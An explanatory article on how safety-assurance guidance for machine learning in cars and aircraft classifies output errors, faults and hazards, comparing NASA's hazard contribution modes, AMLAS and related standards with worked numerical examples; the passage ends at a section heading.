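# How Assurance Guidance Classifies Errors in Machine-Learning Outputs

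## Errors, failures and hazards in systems that use machine learning

In machine learning, a program takes its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Developers collect data, run an algorithm that adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit the data, and then use the trained model on new inputs. Cars use such models to find pedestrians and road signs in camera images, and hospitals use them to look for tumours in X-rays. A bad output in these settings can hurt someone, so engineers have to show beforehand that the whole system is acceptably safe, a process called assurance.

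Perception systems that use machine learning will never be free of mistakes, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Distant objects and fog make images ambiguous, training data have gaps, and learning algorithms do better on common cases than on rare ones. Some models also pick up accidental cues. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Safety guidance therefore has to classify wrong outputs by importance or source and specify how the rest of the system should respond. The five documents discussed here attempt this with a common vocabulary, most of it older than machine learning, but they do not all use it in the same way.

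### What a model puts out, and how it can be wrong

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed-limit sign". A regression model outputs a number, such as the distance in metres to the edge of the lane. An object detector combines the two, giving each object it finds in an image a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a label, and a confidence score. Developers choose a cut-off score and discard the boxes below it.

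Whether an output is right depends on the reference value it is compared with. For an image classifier, this is normally a label that a person attached to the image. A confusion matrix counts the results of these comparisons. The figures below are invented, for a classifier that sorts 1,000 small images into three classes.

| Label | Output "stop sign" | Output "speed-limit sign" | Output "no sign" | Total |
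|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 92 | 3 | 5 | 100 |
| Speed-limit sign | 2 | 190 | 8 | 200 |
| No sign | 9 | 4 | 687 | 700 |

A false negative for stop signs is an image that contains a stop sign but gets a different output, and there are 8 of these. A false positive is an image that gets the output "stop sign" but doesn't contain one, and there are 11. A misclassification is an image of one kind of sign that gets the output for another kind, which happened 3 times in one direction and twice in the other. Each misclassification counts as both a false negative for the true class and a false positive for the predicted class.

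The classifier is 96.9% accurate on the 1,000 images but misses 8% of the stop signs. If it output "no sign" wherever it now outputs "stop sign", it would miss every stop sign and still be 88.6% accurate. This is why Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, warn against relying on a single measure. Lowering the cut-off for reporting a stop sign usually reduces missed signs but increases false alarms, and someone has to decide how many of each are acceptable for the system.

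A confusion matrix has no cell for position errors. Suppose a sign fills a box of 40 by 40 pixels and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. A usual measure of fit is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, which is 1,200 over 2,000, or 0.6. A tester who accepts anything above 0.5 records a correct detection, while one who demands 0.75 records both a false negative and a false positive. One of the example requirements in AMLAS, that the position be within 5 pixels of the true one, would reject the box whatever the overlap.

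### From fault to hazard

Dependability engineering, the study of computer systems that people can justifiably rely on, settled its terms long before neural networks were used in cars. The usual reference, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), defines three words that people often mix up. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers to its users departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and it can lie dormant until some input activates it.

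Suppose a car's detector was trained without images of snow-covered stop signs. That gap in the training data is a fault, and it stays dormant until the car approaches a sign half covered in snow. The detector then computes a confidence of 0.2 where a better model would have computed 0.9. This is an error, but it is still inside the component. Because the score is below the cut-off, the detector reports nothing to the planning software. The detector has now failed, because the error has reached the interface through which another component receives its service. This failure is an external fault for the planner. It causes a new error in the planner's own state, which now represents a junction with no stop sign. The planner sets the car's speed accordingly, and the car does not stop unless something intervenes.

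The car is now entering a junction without right of way. This is a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as when another car is present. It is still a hazard if the road is empty and nobody gets hurt.

Many errors never spread far enough to cause a hazard. Whether an error spreads depends, as Avižienis and colleagues explain, on the structure of the system and on its behaviour. When a car's detector misses a stop sign, the system may have redundancy, either planned, such as a digital map that also records the sign, or unplanned. The car may also never need the wrong part of its state, or may overwrite it in time, for example when it sees the sign from a better angle a few camera frames later. The same false negative is therefore a component failure in every such car but leads to a hazard in only some, and nobody can tell which from the detector's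 output alone.

Safety engineers also use hazard analysis, which, according to the National Academies, usually begins with identifying the dangers a system poses and the component failures that could cause them. Engineers then estimate likelihood and consequences, choose safeguards, and write requirements for the components.

### Two meanings of "error"

In dependability engineering, an error is a deviation from a required state. In machine learning, it is a deviation of the model's output from a label or, where there are no labels, from the best value according to the objective that the training algorithm optimises. In reinforcement learning, for example, where a program learns by trial and reward, the reference is the action that earns the most reward. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) draw this contrast explicitly in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*. Neither a label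 nor a reward is a requirement, but an output that deviates from its label or from the best reward can also violate a requirement, and it is then an error in both senses.

Regulatory texts use the word "error" even more loosely. In the glossary of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, defines a development error as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, a model's bias as an error from wrong assumptions in learning, and a cost function as a measure of the error between predictions and ground truth. A development error in this sense is close to what Avižienis and colleagues call a fault. "Output error" is a less ambiguous name for the difference between an output and its reference value.

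Safety specialists often cannot use the required state as their reference and leave labels to the developers, because nobody can write the required state down. Smith and colleagues cite an argument by Salay and Czarnecki that this is frequently so by design, since a problem with a full specification might not need machine learning. For example, no one has a formula for "there is a car in this image". Developers instead have many images in which people drew boxes around cars, and these examples serve as an incomplete specification.

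Reference labels can be wrong, so a model's measured error rate depends partly on the labels. Annotators leave out boxes, put them in the wrong place or choose the wrong class. Hawkins and colleagues report a case from ophthalmology in which the same model's errors fell by 30% when the labels came from three specialists settling their disagreements instead of from a majority vote among the same three.

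The required state can also be hard to determine. Avižienis and colleagues define failure against a system's function, meaning what it is intended to do, rather than against its written specification. A system can therefore meet its specification and still fail. The fault is then in the specification, and people may notice it only from the consequences. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable".

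### Wrong and harmless, right and dangerous

An output can be incorrect but safe, or correct but unsafe. Hawkins and colleagues compare two misreadings of a 40 mph sign. Each counts as one misclassification in the confusion matrix, but reading the sign as 30 mph only makes the car drive slower than it could, while reading it as 70 mph may make the car speed up by 30 mph. Slowing down can be risky on a busy road, and they claim only that the 30 mph error matters less. With no one close behind, that error is nearly harmless.

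Smith and colleagues describe the opposite case. A lane-keeping function uses a model to find lane markings and estimate the distance to them. Road workers have removed the old markings, but traces remain visible, and the training data included no such roads. The model finds the old lines and accurately estimates the distance to them, so the car follows them and may drift into the neighbouring lane.

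Whether this output is an error depends on the reference. If the reference is the system's function, which is to find the lane, the output is wrong because the model found a line that no longer marks one. If the reference is a set of labels that counts every visible line as a marking, the output is correct to the centimetre. Both descriptions are accurate, but they suggest different repairs. Someone who calls the output an error will want a better model, while someone who calls it correct will look at what the labels and the requirement left out. Here the repair has to start with those omissions, because more training on the same labels would reproduce the behaviour.

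### Requirements, thresholds and conditions of use

A safety requirement is a requirement that a system or component must meet for the system to be acceptably safe. Hawkins and colleagues show how such a requirement changes when it is translated into one for a model. The requirement for the vehicle's perception component is, roughly, that it shall identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position from 50 metres away. For the model, the requirement is that no box it draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. A box of the right size in the wrong place would meet this requirement, so on its own it would have the kind of specification fault that Avižienis and colleagues describe. AMLAS also gives as examples a limit of 5 pixels on position and an accuracy of at least 0.93 in detecting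 people.

An accuracy of 0.93 is measured over many outputs, so a model can meet that requirement and still miss a particular pedestrian. Such a miss is an output error and may well lead to a hazard.

A safety threshold is the limit on an output beyond which the system can enter a hazardous state. Smith and colleagues propose deriving it from the system and then apportioning a share to the model. For example, a car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.8 metres on each side. If the steering can wander by 0.3 metres, 0.5 metres remain for errors in the model's estimate of distance. A team might then require the estimate to be within 0.2 metres. An estimate that is 0.3 metres out fails the requirement but is not dangerous, while one that is 0.6 metres out can take a wheel over the line. If the team had set the requirement at 0.7 metres, an output could satisfy it and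 still be dangerous. This calculation works because distance is a number. There is no such distance between "stop sign" and "speed-limit sign", and Smith and colleagues leave open how to express thresholds for classification.

All of these limits hold for stated conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as motorways, in daylight, in good weather. EASA uses the term for the machine-learning part alone and "operational domain" for the whole system. A car has to detect when it leaves its ODD, and if it uses a learned model to detect fog or darkness, that model will sometimes be wrong too. The description of the ODD can also be incomplete. EASA's glossary uses "novelty" for an input that lies inside every stated range but would have fallen outside the ODD if one more parameter had been included. The road with the removed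 markings is an example, because it is dry, bright and within the speed range, and the ODD does not mention roadworks.

### Safety cases and the five documents

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Many engineers draw it in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), where rectangles hold claims, or goals, and parallelograms hold the strategies for breaking those claims into smaller ones. Rounded rectangles give context, ellipses mark assumptions, and circles at the bottom refer to evidence such as test results. For the stop-sign detector, the top goal might be that its contribution to the hazard "car enters junction without stopping" is acceptably low. The ODD would be the context, and each way the detector could contribute would have its own smaller goal. The AMLAS pattern includes an assumption near the top that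 the safety requirements given to the component are correct. If they are not, the car can leave its lane even when the argument about the component is sound.

The smaller goals in an assurance case depend on how engineers classify what can go wrong. If a car's vision system misses a road sign, an engineer who classifies by output records a false negative. One who classifies by cause records a gap in the training data, or a hardware fault if a cracked lens hid the sign. One who classifies by effect records a car crossing a junction at speed, in the same list as a brake failure, and need not mention machine learning.

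The five documents have different starting points. Smith and colleagues, in work from NASA's Ames Research Center and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, sort outputs by whether they are accurate, expected and hazardous. AMLAS, from the University of York, is a process for building the safety case of a learned component. It includes a log of predicted wrong outputs and troublesome inputs and model states. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, sorts causes and distinguishes a component that has broken from one that works as built but is not good enough. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from Underwriters Laboratories, starts with the safety case and the evidence that each claim in it needs. EASA's concept paper, for which EASA (2026) lists a proposed third issue, starts with effects on the aircraft and the people in it and works back to the model.

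## How NASA Ames researchers sort outputs by accuracy, expectation and hazard

Smith and colleagues presented their scheme at a workshop on AI safety in New York in February 2020. Engineers already had methods for working out how a valve or brake controller can endanger the system around it. Smith's team wanted a comparable method for an ML component, which they call a "learning-enabled component". They use the term "hazard contribution mode" for each way its output can lead to a hazardous system state.

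The nearest established method is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers take one component at a time, list the ways it can fail, and trace how each failure affects the rest of the system. Smith and colleagues also work upwards from the component, but they look for hazard contribution modes, which differ from failure modes. A failure mode may be harmless, as when a detector violates its requirements by drawing two boxes around one parked car but doesn't change where the self-driving car goes. A hazard contribution mode leads to a hazard by definition, even though the output may meet every requirement the component has. An FMEA can miss such a case because nothing has failed, so Smith and colleagues want engineers to use both analyses.

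The 2020 scheme separates failure modes from their causes. Unbalanced training data is a cause, while a lane estimate that takes the car over the line is an instance of a mode. Pai had raised a similar distinction in December 2019 in *Failure Modes in ML*, a message to a system safety mailing list about a published taxonomy of machine-learning failure modes. Some of the taxonomy's entries looked to him like component failures, and others like flaws in the development process that could cause those failures. He asked whether people commonly combined the two.

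### How an output gets its category

An engineer who applies the scheme asks whether the component's performance was expected, whether the output was accurate, and whether it was hazardous. Only hazardous outputs belong to a mode, which leaves four:

| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | Expected and Accurate (EA) | Expected with Error (EE) |
| Unexpected performance | Unexpected and Accurate (UA) | Unexpected with Error (UE) |

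Smith and colleagues define accurate outputs as "globally optimal", meaning that they match the reference value or, for a regression model, come very close to it.

Accuracy here describes a single output, unlike the 96.9% in the confusion matrix, which is an average for the classifier. A label is either right or wrong, but a regression model's output can be slightly off, so somebody has to decide how far off still counts as accurate. The researchers call this limit the bound on accuracy.

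The heading "with error" covers two kinds of output. An output outside the accuracy bound that still meets the component's requirement is "not accurate" but operationally acceptable. An output that violates the requirement is a failure.

Engineers derive the safety threshold from the surrounding system, separately from the accuracy bound and the requirement, so it can lie inside either of them. An output can therefore be accurate, not accurate or failed, and in each case safe or unsafe.

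### Five errors in one distance estimate

The numbers in this example are invented. A car drives on the right-hand side of a road, with oncoming traffic to its left and an empty paved shoulder to its right. A model estimates the distance from the car's left wheels to the centre line, and the steering keeps this estimate at 0.38 metres. The steering can wander by 0.30 metres, so a wheel can cross the line if the model overestimates the distance by more than the remaining 0.08 metres, which is the safety threshold. The development team counts an estimate as accurate if it is within 0.10 metres of the true distance, and the requirement allows an error of 0.20 metres in either direction.

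A plus sign in the table means the model overestimates the distance to the line. The third column shows the distance left when the steering has drifted as far towards the line as it can.

| Error (m) | True distance (m) | Room left (m) | Accuracy and requirement | Safety | Mode, if the performance was expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | 0.33 | 0.03 | Accurate | Safe | None |
| +0.09 | 0.29 | −0.01 | Accurate | Unsafe | EA |
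| +0.15 | 0.23 | −0.07 | Not accurate, but acceptable | Unsafe | EE |
| +0.25 | 0.13 | −0.17 | Failed | Unsafe | EE |
| −0.15 | 0.53 | 0.23 | Not accurate, but acceptable | Safe | None |

Smith and colleagues show these five cases, without numbers, in a diagram of their scheme. The errors of +0.15 and −0.15 are equally large, but only the overestimate is dangerous, because an underestimate moves the car towards the shoulder. If there were a cyclist on the shoulder, the team would need a threshold on that side too.

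The error of +0.09 is both accurate and unsafe only because the safety threshold of 0.08 lies inside the accuracy band of 0.10. If the steering kept the estimate at 0.42 metres instead of 0.38, the threshold would be 0.12, and no accurate estimate could be unsafe. At 0.60 metres, the threshold would be 0.30, and the error of +0.25 would be a safe failure, meaning inaccurate but not dangerous. The classification includes safe failures, but none of the five errors in the diagram is one.

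In this example, the EA mode results from setting the limits in the wrong order. The team should have worked out the threshold first and derived the requirement from it. It can now either keep the car farther from the line or reduce the permitted overestimate to 0.08 metres. If it changes the requirement, the error of +0.09 becomes a failure, which an ordinary FMEA could find. The team would then also have to narrow the accuracy band, because otherwise the same estimate would be both accurate and failed, and no category covers that combination.

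### Accurate about the wrong thing

Smith and colleagues illustrate the EA mode with a road whose lane markings have been removed, where the car follows the traces of an old line. The output here is accurate in a different sense, as an estimate of the distance to the old line. Suppose that the old line lies 0.60 metres to the left of the current line and that the model estimates the distance to the old line perfectly. The car stays 0.38 metres to the right of the old line, so its left wheels are 0.22 metres over the current line, even before the steering wanders.

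A perfect estimate would have removed the danger shown in the table. On the road with the old markings, the estimate is already perfect, but the car is in the wrong lane because the model measures the distance to the wrong object, so tightening the accuracy band would not help.

The choice of reference value determines both whether this output is an error and which category it belongs to. The error is zero when measured against the line that the model found, so the output belongs to the EA mode. Against the valid line, the estimate is 0.60 metres too large, three times what the requirement allows, so the output has failed and belongs to the EE mode.

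Their example of the UA mode has the same structure. An unmanned aircraft has learned to avoid collisions by trial and reward, and banking left works well in some situations. Another aircraft then appears head-on at short range. The rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right, so that each passes on the other's left. The other aircraft's human pilot banks right, but the unmanned aircraft banks left. Since they are facing each other, both turn towards the same side and may collide.

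Banking left counted as accurate only because it earned the most reward. If the developers had subtracted reward for left turns in head-on encounters, the same turn would have counted as an error. Both examples of accurate but hazardous outputs depend on an incomplete reference, which omits the roadworks in one case and the rule about turning right in the other. In the diagram, by contrast, the reference is right, and an accurate output can be hazardous because the safety threshold is tighter than the accuracy band.

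Smith and colleagues describe the EA mode in general terms as an over-approximation of the safe operating states, which means that the developers treated some unsafe states as safe. This description covers both a threshold that lies inside the accuracy band and an incomplete reference. A team can find the first problem by comparing the threshold with the band, but it may learn of the second only from an accident, because the measured error is low.

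### What counts as expected

Smith and colleagues define expected performance as the required output or behaviour for inputs that the system requirements cover. Developers expect it because the model did at least as well during validation, the testing that precedes deployment. Unexpected performance is output, behaviour or effects on the system that nobody anticipated and that did not appear in validation. It includes the effects of interactions between seemingly unrelated parts of the system.

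Their example of the EE mode is a lane-keeping car on an ordinary road with clear markings. Small errors come from the sensors, the camera's position, image processing and the merging of data from several sensors. If the developers do not allow for these errors, the model may place the line too far away, and a steering correction meant to keep the car in its lane takes it out instead. In the numerical example, a model error of +0.05 metres is safe by itself, but if a badly aligned camera adds another 0.07 metres, the total is 0.12 and a wheel can cross the line. Deliberately altering the input can have the same effect.

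The researchers illustrate the UE mode with a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, in poor visibility. The detector misses the person and the car does not brake. The detector may have done well on average in validation, where developers measure its sensitivity (the share of real pedestrians it finds) and its specificity (the share of cases without a pedestrian in which it correctly reports none). Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, 10 of them in dark clothes at night, and the detector misses all 10 and 5 others. Its sensitivity is 98.5%, so the team can expect about 15 misses in every 1,000 pedestrians, but it may not notice that most of them happen in one situation. That situation may be common on an unlit road, where the detector may miss nearly everyone.

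The authors suggest two particular causes of unexpected performance. One is insufficient validation. The other is dataset shift, a difference between the data used in development and the data that the component meets in use, which they divide into three types:

- In covariate shift, the inputs have a different distribution. For example, a car trained mostly on daytime images now drives mostly at night.
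- In prior shift, the distribution of outputs is different, as when pedestrians are much more common near a school than they were in the training images.
- In concept shift, the joint distribution of inputs and outputs changes. A road authority might start to use yellow for lines that it used to paint white, so that the same yellow line now calls for a different output.

The boundary between expected and unexpected performance is less clear than the boundary between accurate and inaccurate outputs, partly because of how "expected" is defined. If expected performance is the required output, a failed output cannot be expected, but the EE mode includes failures. The definition works better if "expected" describes the whole pattern of performance that developers saw in validation, including the mistakes.

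The training data contained no roads with removed lane markings, so validation could hardly have revealed the problem, but the researchers still classify the output as expected. Their reason seems to be that the EA mode arises when developers fail to account for a condition that the system's safety analysis had already identified as a possible source of hazards. If so, whether the output counts as expected depends on whether a safety engineer had listed removed lane markings as such a condition. An accident investigator would therefore need the project's records to tell EA from UA, since the road, the model and the output are the same in both cases.

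### Why prevention suits some modes and run-time detection others

Smith and colleagues see little intrinsic difference between expected and unexpected modes, and they think many of the causes overlap. They separate the two modes because engineers have to deal with them differently. Developers can prepare for known hazards, but for unknown ones they have to rely more on parts of the system that detect problems as they happen.

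To prevent accurate but hazardous outputs, developers start with the list of known conditions that can lead to hazards. They include these conditions in the training and validation data, add a penalty for them to the training objective, and test the model thoroughly under them. To prevent hazardous outputs with error, they derive a safety threshold for the model from the system's threshold, then account for it in the data, the training objective and the tests.

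A change to the training objective can be simple. Many regression models are trained by minimising the square of the error, e², which gives 0.0225 for both an overestimate and an underestimate of 0.15 metres. For the lane-keeping car, developers could add a penalty of ten times the amount by which an overestimate exceeds 0.08 metres. The total for the underestimate would still be 0.0225, but the total for the overestimate would be 0.7225, so training would strongly discourage it. This would not help on the road with the old markings, because the labels there contain no overestimate to penalise.

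None of these measures can target a condition that nobody has thought of, though some may prevent unexpected modes by accident because the causes overlap. For more direct evidence, the researchers ask for a comprehensive description of the operating environment, training data that are relevant, balanced, complete and accurate, and validation in the contexts where the system will work. These steps make unexpected modes rarer but do not eliminate them.

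The authors therefore add protection at the level of the whole system:

- A run-time monitor, which is a separate program that checks the component during operation, can look for outputs that violate the safety limits.
- The system can disengage a hazardous output or the whole component. The authors suggest basing this decision on a numerical measure of confidence, as Asaadi, Denney and Pai propose in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2019).
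- The system can perform the same function in two sufficiently different ways and react when the results disagree. A second detector with a heat-sensing camera, for instance, might find the pedestrian whose clothes match the background.

Pai, with Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, later examined how well such protection works in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023). They studied designs in which a trusted monitor watches an untrusted ML function and switches to a backup when something goes wrong, and found that monitors have the most trouble with surprises. Many monitors that look for inputs unlike the training data are themselves built with machine learning. A monitor that checks whether the system has left its operating domain needs a complete description of that domain, which is hard to write for a perception function. Some inputs that look ordinary can still make the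 model fail, and engineers can hardly specify a monitor for these because nobody knew about them beforehand.

The collision-avoidance example shows the same limitation. A monitor that blocks left turns in head-on encounters would be easy to build, but only someone who had already thought of the problem would build it. That person could also have changed the reward, and the mode would then have been expected. To catch surprises, engineers need monitors that do not depend on knowing the particular danger, such as a comparison between two different detectors.

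Monitors also matter for certification. Aviation engineers assign development assurance levels from A, the most demanding, to E. A highly assured monitor can allow them to develop the function it watches to a lower level. According to Fenn and colleagues, even if the monitor and the backup are at level A, current practice requires at least level C for the ML function. It also requires the monitor to correctly detect every failure condition of the function in all operating conditions. They doubt that an ML function can currently satisfy either requirement. The 2020 paper is right that unexpected modes call for run-time detection, but engineers cannot yet count on it to catch them all.

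### The argument for the EA mode

The EA, EE, UA and UE modes would each have their own argument pattern in a safety case. A pattern is a template in Goal Structuring Notation with blanks for details such as the component's name and the hazard. Smith and colleagues print only the EA pattern, to save space. Its top goal is the claim that this mode is acceptably managed for a particular component, and a context node names the hazardous state the component contributes to. A team has to fill in the pattern again for each such hazard.

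Two strands of argument support the top goal. In the first, the team claims for each of the component's outputs either that the output is not hazardous when it is accurate, or that something masks its value when it exceeds the safety threshold. The masking claim rests on an explicit assumption that the system can detect the violation. The second strand covers the general causes of the mode, with a goal for mitigating each one, such as including known hazardous conditions in the training data.

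A team could test the claim that accurate outputs are harmless on the invented car. If an estimate of 0.38 metres is accurate, the true distance is between 0.28 and 0.48 metres. The steering can wander by 0.30 metres, so at a true distance of 0.28 metres a wheel can cross the line by 2 centimetres, and the claim is false for this car. If the steering kept the estimate at 0.42 metres, the true distance would be at least 0.32 metres and the claim would be true.

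If the team leaves the car where it is, they have to argue that the system masks unsafe values. But the steering holds the estimate at 0.38 metres in all five rows of the table. Two rows are safe and three are not, so a monitor that receives only the estimate cannot distinguish the safe rows from the unsafe ones. Fenn and colleagues raise the same problem for monitors that check only a function's outputs, since it is difficult to define a safe output without knowing the input.

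The monitor could use a second sensor, but to tell an error of +0.05 from one of +0.09, the sensor would have to measure the distance to within about 2 centimetres. A team with a sensor that accurate could use it to steer instead. On the road with the old markings, this sensor might measure the distance to the old line too, so the monitor would need another kind of information, such as a current map of roadworks.

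When a team chooses the claim about masking, its argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption about detection. Goal Structuring Notation allows assumptions without evidence, so a reviewer who accepts this one accepts the hardest part of the argument unsupported. The team should replace the assumption with a goal and support that goal with tests that show how often the monitor detects a violation.

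Another weakness of the strand about causes is that it covers only identified causes. This is reasonable for an expected mode, where the developers know the dangerous conditions. A similar strand for the UA mode would have to include dataset shift and insufficient validation, and evidence against these is always incomplete.

The authors also propose a higher-level pattern that combines the four into a claim that the component's total contribution to the system's hazards is acceptable. This pattern relies on a rule that if each mode is under control, the total contribution is too, which holds only if the modes cover every way the component can contribute. But the authors say they do not intend their characterisation of the modes to be complete. They also acknowledge that a component's contribution often depends on its interactions with other components, which they do not analyse.

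### Late and missing outputs

The four modes describe outputs that have a value and arrive on time. Software engineers also consider other possibilities, using established methods such as Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design, in which they go through a list of guidewords and ask what would happen in each case. Fenn and colleagues give five of these guidewords: omission (the output never comes), commission (an output comes when it should not), early, late, and value (the output is wrong).

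The EE and UE modes cover wrong values well. They also cover false alarms, such as a stop sign reported where there is none, because an engineer can compare the output with a label indicating that there is no sign.

A late output is harder to classify. Suppose the car is drifting towards the centre line at 0.5 metres per second, and the model's accurate estimate arrives 0.2 seconds late. The car is now 0.10 metres closer to the line than estimated, which is beyond the safety threshold of 0.08. If the reference is the true distance when the camera took the picture, the error is zero and the output is accurate and hazardous. If the reference is the distance when the steering uses the estimate, the error is +0.10, which is at the edge of the accuracy band, and a slightly longer delay would move the output from the EA mode to the EE mode. Smith and colleagues do not specify which moment to use.

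A missing output has no value, so it has no error and does not fit any of the five magnitudes. It is clearly a failure, and an FMEA would include it. Engineers who use both analyses, as the researchers advise, would therefore catch it, but the pattern that combines the four modes would not show it. A missing output may at least be easy to notice. Fenn and colleagues observe that systems usually detect a loss of function more readily than a wrong result, and they expect the same of machine learning.

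An object detector can blur the difference between a wrong value and an omission, because it may send an empty list when it finds nothing. The list arrives on time and looks the same whether the road is empty or the detector has missed a pedestrian. An analyst could classify the miss as a wrong value, because the list's contents are wrong, or as an omission, because the pedestrian is missing from it. Fenn and colleagues think analysts may need new guidewords for machine learning and more guidance on interpreting the old ones, but they leave this to future work.

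### Limits and later use

Smith and colleagues present the scheme as a guide to systematic thinking rather than a complete list of dangers. The effects of a mode depend on the component, the system and its surroundings, so their examples are only illustrative. They do not apply the scheme to a real system, and they leave open how to determine the limits on which the categories depend. The measures they recommend also have problems. For example, very diverse training data may prevent the training algorithm from settling on a solution, and mathematical proofs of robustness may be of limited use against unlikely dangers.

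The researchers also hypothesize that the scheme works for every type of machine learning. Their examples support this for models that learn from labelled data and for programs that learn from rewards. For unsupervised learning, where a program looks for patterns in unlabelled data, they list sources of error, such as too little data or a badly chosen objective, but give no example of a hazard.

Smith and colleagues planned to build the modes into AdvoCATE, their software for writing assurance cases, with templates for the analysis and a library of argument patterns. The scheme has had little visible influence on other researchers. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's publication record for the paper shows two citations in Scopus. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024) cites the paper.

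Two later works that Pai co-wrote do not cite the modes. One is the study of aviation designs by Fenn and colleagues, although it also deals with controlling an untrusted component. The other is *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), a NASA report meant to help the US Federal Aviation Administration write guidance. The report uses a simpler vocabulary, in which error is the difference between an output and the required response. An output is correct if its error is within the bounds that the requirement sets, and otherwise it has failed.

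In these terms, four of the five estimates for the invented car are correct and only the error of +0.25 is a failure. The errors of +0.09 and +0.15 can both put a wheel over the line, but they no longer have a category of their own. Agogino and colleagues instead insist that someone validate the requirement, and a proper validation should reveal that 0.20 metres is too much for this road. They also ask for separate assurance that the component does not contribute to dangerous conditions of the aircraft. This is tidier than the 2020 scheme, but it depends on the validation. If the reviewers overlook the mistake in the requirement, they will record an unsafe output as correct, whereas the older scheme would at least prompt them to ask about accurate outputs that are hazardous.

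Agogino and colleagues also use input categories that Pai developed with other colleagues. Nominal inputs are ordinary ones within the operational design domain, edge and corner cases lie at its limits, and outliers lie outside it. "Novelty" has much the same meaning as in EASA's glossary, but it also covers inputs that somebody has wrongly placed outside the domain. Agogino and colleagues suggest dividing the domain into these categories and examining how the component could affect the system in each. Engineers can compare an input with a written description of the domain, which is easier than deciding afterwards whether anyone had expected an output. The pedestrian in dark clothes would probably be an edge case if the description includes driving at night. The old lane markings would again be a novelty, so engineers would have to add roadworks to the description before planning for them.

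## How AMLAS treats erroneous outputs and inputs

In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues have the team write down what the model must do for the system to be safe, and a wrong output then falls under whichever requirement it violates. A pedestrian detector and a cancer-screening model have different kinds of error because they can harm people in different ways. Engineers who use the hazard contribution modes instead sort every hazardous output into one of four fixed categories.

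AMLAS has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Teams deal with errors mostly in the first two stages, where they decide which outputs count as wrong, and in the last, where they decide how the system should handle the wrong outputs that remain.

### From the crossing to the detector

The guidance's main example is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The hazard, which the guidance leaves implicit, is that the car approaches an occupied crossing too fast to stop. Before AMLAS begins, safety engineers analyse the whole car and work out how the ML component's outputs could contribute to such a hazard. Hawkins and colleagues call these contributions "failure conditions", although aviation uses the term for effects on the aircraft.

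AMLAS illustrates how a machine-learning failure can lead to a hazard with a simplified chain of events, adapted from the aviation software guidance DO-178C. The case of the snow-covered stop sign follows the same pattern, in which the detector's failure led to an error in the planner and then to a hazard. A linear chain cannot show a hazard that needs two causes at once, such as worn brakes and a detection that comes half a second late. The analysis of the whole car has to cover those combinations.

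The engineers then give the component its own requirement, to identify pedestrians at the crossing in their correct position from 50 metres away. The requirement doesn't mention machine learning, and how strict it has to be depends on the rest of the car. For example, if the car may overlook one pedestrian in 1,000 and its radar overlooks one in 20 (both figures are invented), the detector may overlook one in 50, provided the two sensors miss people independently. If both tend to miss small children, the detector has to miss fewer than that. The guidance allows a team to count this redundancy, and also human supervision, provided they account for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

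### Performance and robustness

A developer cannot test a model against "correct position", so in the second stage the team translates the component's requirement into ML safety requirements. These must include both performance and robustness requirements. Performance requirements set a level for something measurable, such as classification accuracy. For the pedestrian detector, the guidance's examples are the 5-pixel limit on position in each frame and an accuracy of at least 0.93 in identifying the presence of a person. Robustness requirements concern inputs that differ from the training data but resemble it, perhaps because the road has flooded or a sensor is failing. The guidance's examples are that the detector performs as required across a defined range of lighting conditions and identifies people whatever their pose.

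A team can now sort the detector's mistakes. The outputs in this table are invented.

| Output | Requirement it counts against |
|---|---|
| A box 8 pixels away from the pedestrian | Position within 5 pixels |
| No box for a man crossing in plain view | Presence, 0.93 |
| No box for a man crouching to tie his shoe | Presence, 0.93, and robustness to pose |
| A box around a person on a poster | Presence, if "accuracy" includes false alarms |
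| A correct box that arrives half a second late | None of these |

The model's requirements do not cover late bounding boxes because their timing depends on the hardware. Hawkins and colleagues leave real-time targets to tests of the integrated component, which cover late outputs more clearly than the hazard contribution modes do.

Of the two performance requirements, the position requirement applies to each frame, so a single bad box violates it, and any trained detector will probably draw one eventually. The presence requirement only limits a rate, and it is ambiguous because "accuracy" could mean the share of frames the detector gets right or the share of pedestrians it finds. Suppose a test has 1,000 frames, 100 of them with a pedestrian, and the detector misses 60 of the 100 but raises no false alarms. Its accuracy is 0.94 under the first meaning, which passes, and 0.40 under the second,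 which fails.

To check the robustness requirements, the team measures performance separately for each condition. A detector might be right in 95% of 9,000 daytime frames and 80% of 1,000 frames at dusk. Its overall accuracy of 93.5% is enough, but it fails the lighting requirement. The team can only check conditions that someone has listed, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The guidance describes a data set with 16,856 combinations of 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. If the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning, nobody knows the model's error rate in those conditions. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will have such gaps, and ask the team to explain why they do not matter.

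### Weighing errors and finding new ones

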